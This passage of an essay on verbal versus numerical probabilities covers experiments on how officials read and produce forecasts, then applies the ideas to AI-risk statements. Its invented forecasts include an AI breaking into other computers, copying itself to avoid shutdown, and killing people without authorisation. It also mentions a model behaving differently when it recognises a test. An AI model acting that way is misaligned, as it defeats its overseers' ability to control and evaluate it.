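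Participants could reopen the scale before answering. This helped people who were given only the word, but they still did worse than people who saw the range. About one in ten of those given only the word answered roughly 50 percent and gave almost the same figure for the lowest and highest probability the analyst could have meant. Mandel and Irwin suspect that for these people the words don't correspond to numbers.

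Even with the range in front of them, three in ten people still gave a best estimate outside it. Printing the range beside the word also creates a new ambiguity. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word, but a reader may take it as the analyst's own uncertainty. An analyst who is sure that the chance is between 70 and 75 percent can't convey this, because the scale fixes the range. Mandel and Irwin therefore recommend dropping the word and giving a range for the forecast itself. Mastrandrea and colleagues gave the IPCC's authors similar advice in 2010, preferring a range such as "90–95%" without any of the scale's terms when the authors have enough information.

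A writer who wants to keep a word like "unlikely" alongside the number should probably put the number first, since "unlikely (20% likelihood)" damaged the volcanologist's credibility more than the number alone did.

*Tristan Caplan's Tetlockian Glossary* suggests a remedy that takes less work, which Caplan credits to his son. Every serious book would open with a list of the probabilities its author attaches to words such as "likely". Most readers would probably soon forget the list, given how little a scale helped Mandel and Irwin's participants. But it would stop the author from choosing a flattering meaning afterwards, and critics could use it to score the author's forecasts. Wide ranges would still leave the author some room to choose. Caplan's own list gives "possible" a range of 1 to 35 percent, so if the event happened he could claim any score from 0.42 to 0.98.

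Replacing a word with a number can also remove advice that the word implied, as with "unlikely" in the stock-market experiments. The adviser can avoid this by giving the forecast and the advice separately: "There is a 20 percent chance that the stock will rise substantially. I would not buy it." The client can check the figure over many forecasts, but can't check the advice in the same way, because it depends partly on how much the client can afford to lose.

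### What numbers do to the people who use them

People who object to numerical probabilities often predict that the numbers will mislead decision makers. The 2007 American estimate on Iraq's stability left out figures because they would imply more rigour than its writers intended. If that fear is right, a president who reads "65 percent" should be more willing to act than one who reads "likely".

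Friedman and colleagues tested this in 2015 on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and on a larger group recruited online. In one invented case, Islamic State was holding three American aid workers in Syria. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to rescue them alive. Others read the same case with "65 percent" and "80 percent" in place of those phrases.

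Among 199 of the officials, average support for the raid on a seven-point scale was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting until more information arrived was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The online participants were also more cautious with numbers. The other 208 officials read about the raid, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Their overall support for action was about the same in both formats. So the evidence that numbers made officials more cautious is mixed, but there is no sign that numbers made anyone more eager to act.

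A possible explanation is that participants could multiply the numbers. The chance that the hostages are there and come out alive is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52 percent, which sounds worse than "likely" followed by "very likely". Some participants may instead have distrusted a plan that came with percentages. Friedman and colleagues didn't establish the reason, and they accept that caution isn't always right.

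Numbers did worse in the second experiment. Participants estimated the chance that 35 statements were true, using either percentages or seven official words. Most were factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. Friedman and colleagues replaced each word with the average figure people meant by it, rounded the percentages in the same way, and calculated Brier scores. The table shows how much worse the scores were when people answered in percentages.

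| Group | Officials | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14% worse | 11% worse |
| Without the worst-scoring quarter | 5% worse | 3% worse |
| Better-scoring half | No clear difference | No clear difference |

People who used numbers were too certain. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50, while their verbal estimates were 19 points away. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a nearly sure analyst who gives a number starts from 100 percent and comes down to 95 or 90, while the same analyst using words might choose "very likely", which covers estimates as low as 80 percent on the official American scale.

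The size of this loss depends on how the words are converted into numbers. Other methods give 6 to 11 percent for the officials. The comparison also favours words, because it assumes that every reader gives a word the same meaning. But the basic result held under every method. It matters for AI risk because most people who give a p(doom) have never had their forecasts scored, so they may resemble the weaker officials more than they resemble superforecasters.

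Friedman and colleagues still favour numbers on balance. They expect that trained analysts with time to think would do better than survey volunteers. They ask only that supporters of numbers not call precision a "free lunch".

Readers also need some practice with numerical probabilities. When President Obama's advisers gave him conflicting probabilities that they had located Osama bin Laden, he concluded that the odds were "fifty-fifty". Friedman thinks he should have concluded that the probability was about two-thirds. Heard accepts Friedman's arithmetic, and replies that a president who asks for probabilities should have people with him who know how to combine them.

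Numbers are most useful for comparisons, where a word scale doesn't help at all. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told Obama that sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan offered "the best prospect for success". The claim would have been true whether the troops raised the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent or from 50 to 90 percent. Anthropic's description of a model's risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models" also leaves out the size of the increase.

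### Grading before the deadline

A forecaster who publishes intermediate figures can get some feedback before the deadline. Suppose she expects the longest task an AI system can complete to grow from 10 hours of human work to 80 within a year, and it reaches 40. That is two of the three doublings she expected, so she can say progress ran at 67 percent of the forecast pace. A critic can reply that the systems gained only 30 of the expected 70 hours, or 43 percent. They should agree beforehand whether to count doublings or hours. Neither percentage is a Brier score, and unless she also gave a probability of reaching 80 hours, nobody can tell whether the shortfall should surprise her.

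A language model could grade old predictions in far more articles than a person could, but it would have to decide what each vague phrase meant. If a columnist called a war possible and it didn't happen, his Brier score would be 0.26 if the grader read "possible" as 51 percent, the figure given by the models in Petridis and colleagues' study, and 0.14 if it used the human average of 37 percent. His place in a ranking of columnists could depend on which reading the grader used.

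It would be safer to have a model pick out only the predictions that already include an event, a deadline and a probability, and leave the rest ungraded. The most informative result about many columnists would be that they made few such predictions.

### Rewriting "AI poses a non-trivial risk"

Suppose that in January 2027 a researcher is about to write this sentence but decides to publish forecasts instead. The probabilities below are invented. Some of the events come from the law and the forecasting projects, because definitions for them already exist.

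| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Break-in:** a developer reports that its AI system entered another organisation's computers without permission, in an incident that began in 2027 | End of 2027 | 80% |
| **Escape:** METR or a government AI institute reports that an AI system copied itself and avoided shutdown for 30 days | End of 2030 | 15% |
| **Disaster:** an official inquiry finds that an AI system acting without authorisation killed more than 50 people or did over $1 billion in damage | End of 2032 | 10% |
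| **Catastrophe:** AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years | End of 2050 | 8% if an escape has happened by the end of 2030, 2% if not |

The overall chance of catastrophe follows from the last row and the chance of an escape:

$$0.15 \times 8\% + 0.85 \times 2\% = 2.9\%$$

Readers can now see how small a risk the researcher meant by "non-trivial". The escape forecast is also an early indicator. In January 2031, her estimate should be 2 percent if nothing has escaped and 8 percent if something has, assuming no other relevant news. "Non-trivial" would have fitted both of these figures and her original one, so readers couldn't have told whether she had changed her mind.

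To write the forecasts, the researcher also has to decide whether an accident like Anthropic's misconfigured test counts as a break-in, which her original sentence left open. If it does, her 80 percent may be too low. She also has to rely on companies to report their own incidents. If they don't, the forecast resolves as "no" however many break-ins there were.

If a developer does report a break-in and there is no escape or disaster, she will score 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. A sceptic who had given the same events 50, 1 and 1 percent would score 0.25 on the break-in and almost 0 on the others. Her average would be better only because of the break-in, the event least informative about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. No one can score both halves of the catastrophe forecast, because there either will or won't have been an escape by the end of 2030.

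Rewriting the statement as forecasts also loses some of its meaning. "AI poses a non-trivial risk" covers dangers that nobody has listed, such as people gradually handing over control without any single incident that an inquiry could examine. The catastrophe forecast covers some of these dangers, but only if they kill enormous numbers of people. More forecasts would cover more of them but not all, so the researcher should add that the list of forecasts is incomplete.

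With only the figure of 2.9 percent, she would also lose the implication that somebody should act. She could state her recommendation in a separate sentence, for example that developers should stop training larger models if an escape happens. Somebody who shares her probabilities could then disagree with her about stopping.

### When "possible" is enough

"Possible" now has several definitions. It is "undetermined" on the DIA's chart and 1 to 35 percent in Caplan's glossary. A scale proposed in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, puts it at 30 to 50 percent. In the proposal's example, ChatGPT applied the scale to the chance of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine and answered "Possible (30–50%)". The proposal recommends such answers as material for analysts to argue with.

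Kent kept the word "possible" for cases where the evidence gives no basis for odds. Similarly, when scientists understand a process poorly, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to assign even a level of confidence, and to describe how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

Suppose a laboratory notices that one of its models behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test, and nobody yet knows how to measure what the tests miss. The laboratory can honestly say, "It is possible that the model has dangerous abilities we haven't found." Colleagues who had trusted the tests then learn that they can't rule this out. "A serious possibility" would be worse, because it suggests that the laboratory has estimated the odds when it hasn't.

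A vague word becomes harder to defend once a laboratory has to decide whether to release a model. Friedman argues that people who call subjective probabilities meaningless don't act as if they were, and this applies to the laboratory too. If it would hold back a model with a 10 percent chance of dangerous hidden abilities but releases this one, it has treated the chance as lower than 10 percent. It may have little evidence for that judgment, but it can still publish the 10 percent limit and explain why it thinks the model's risk is below it.
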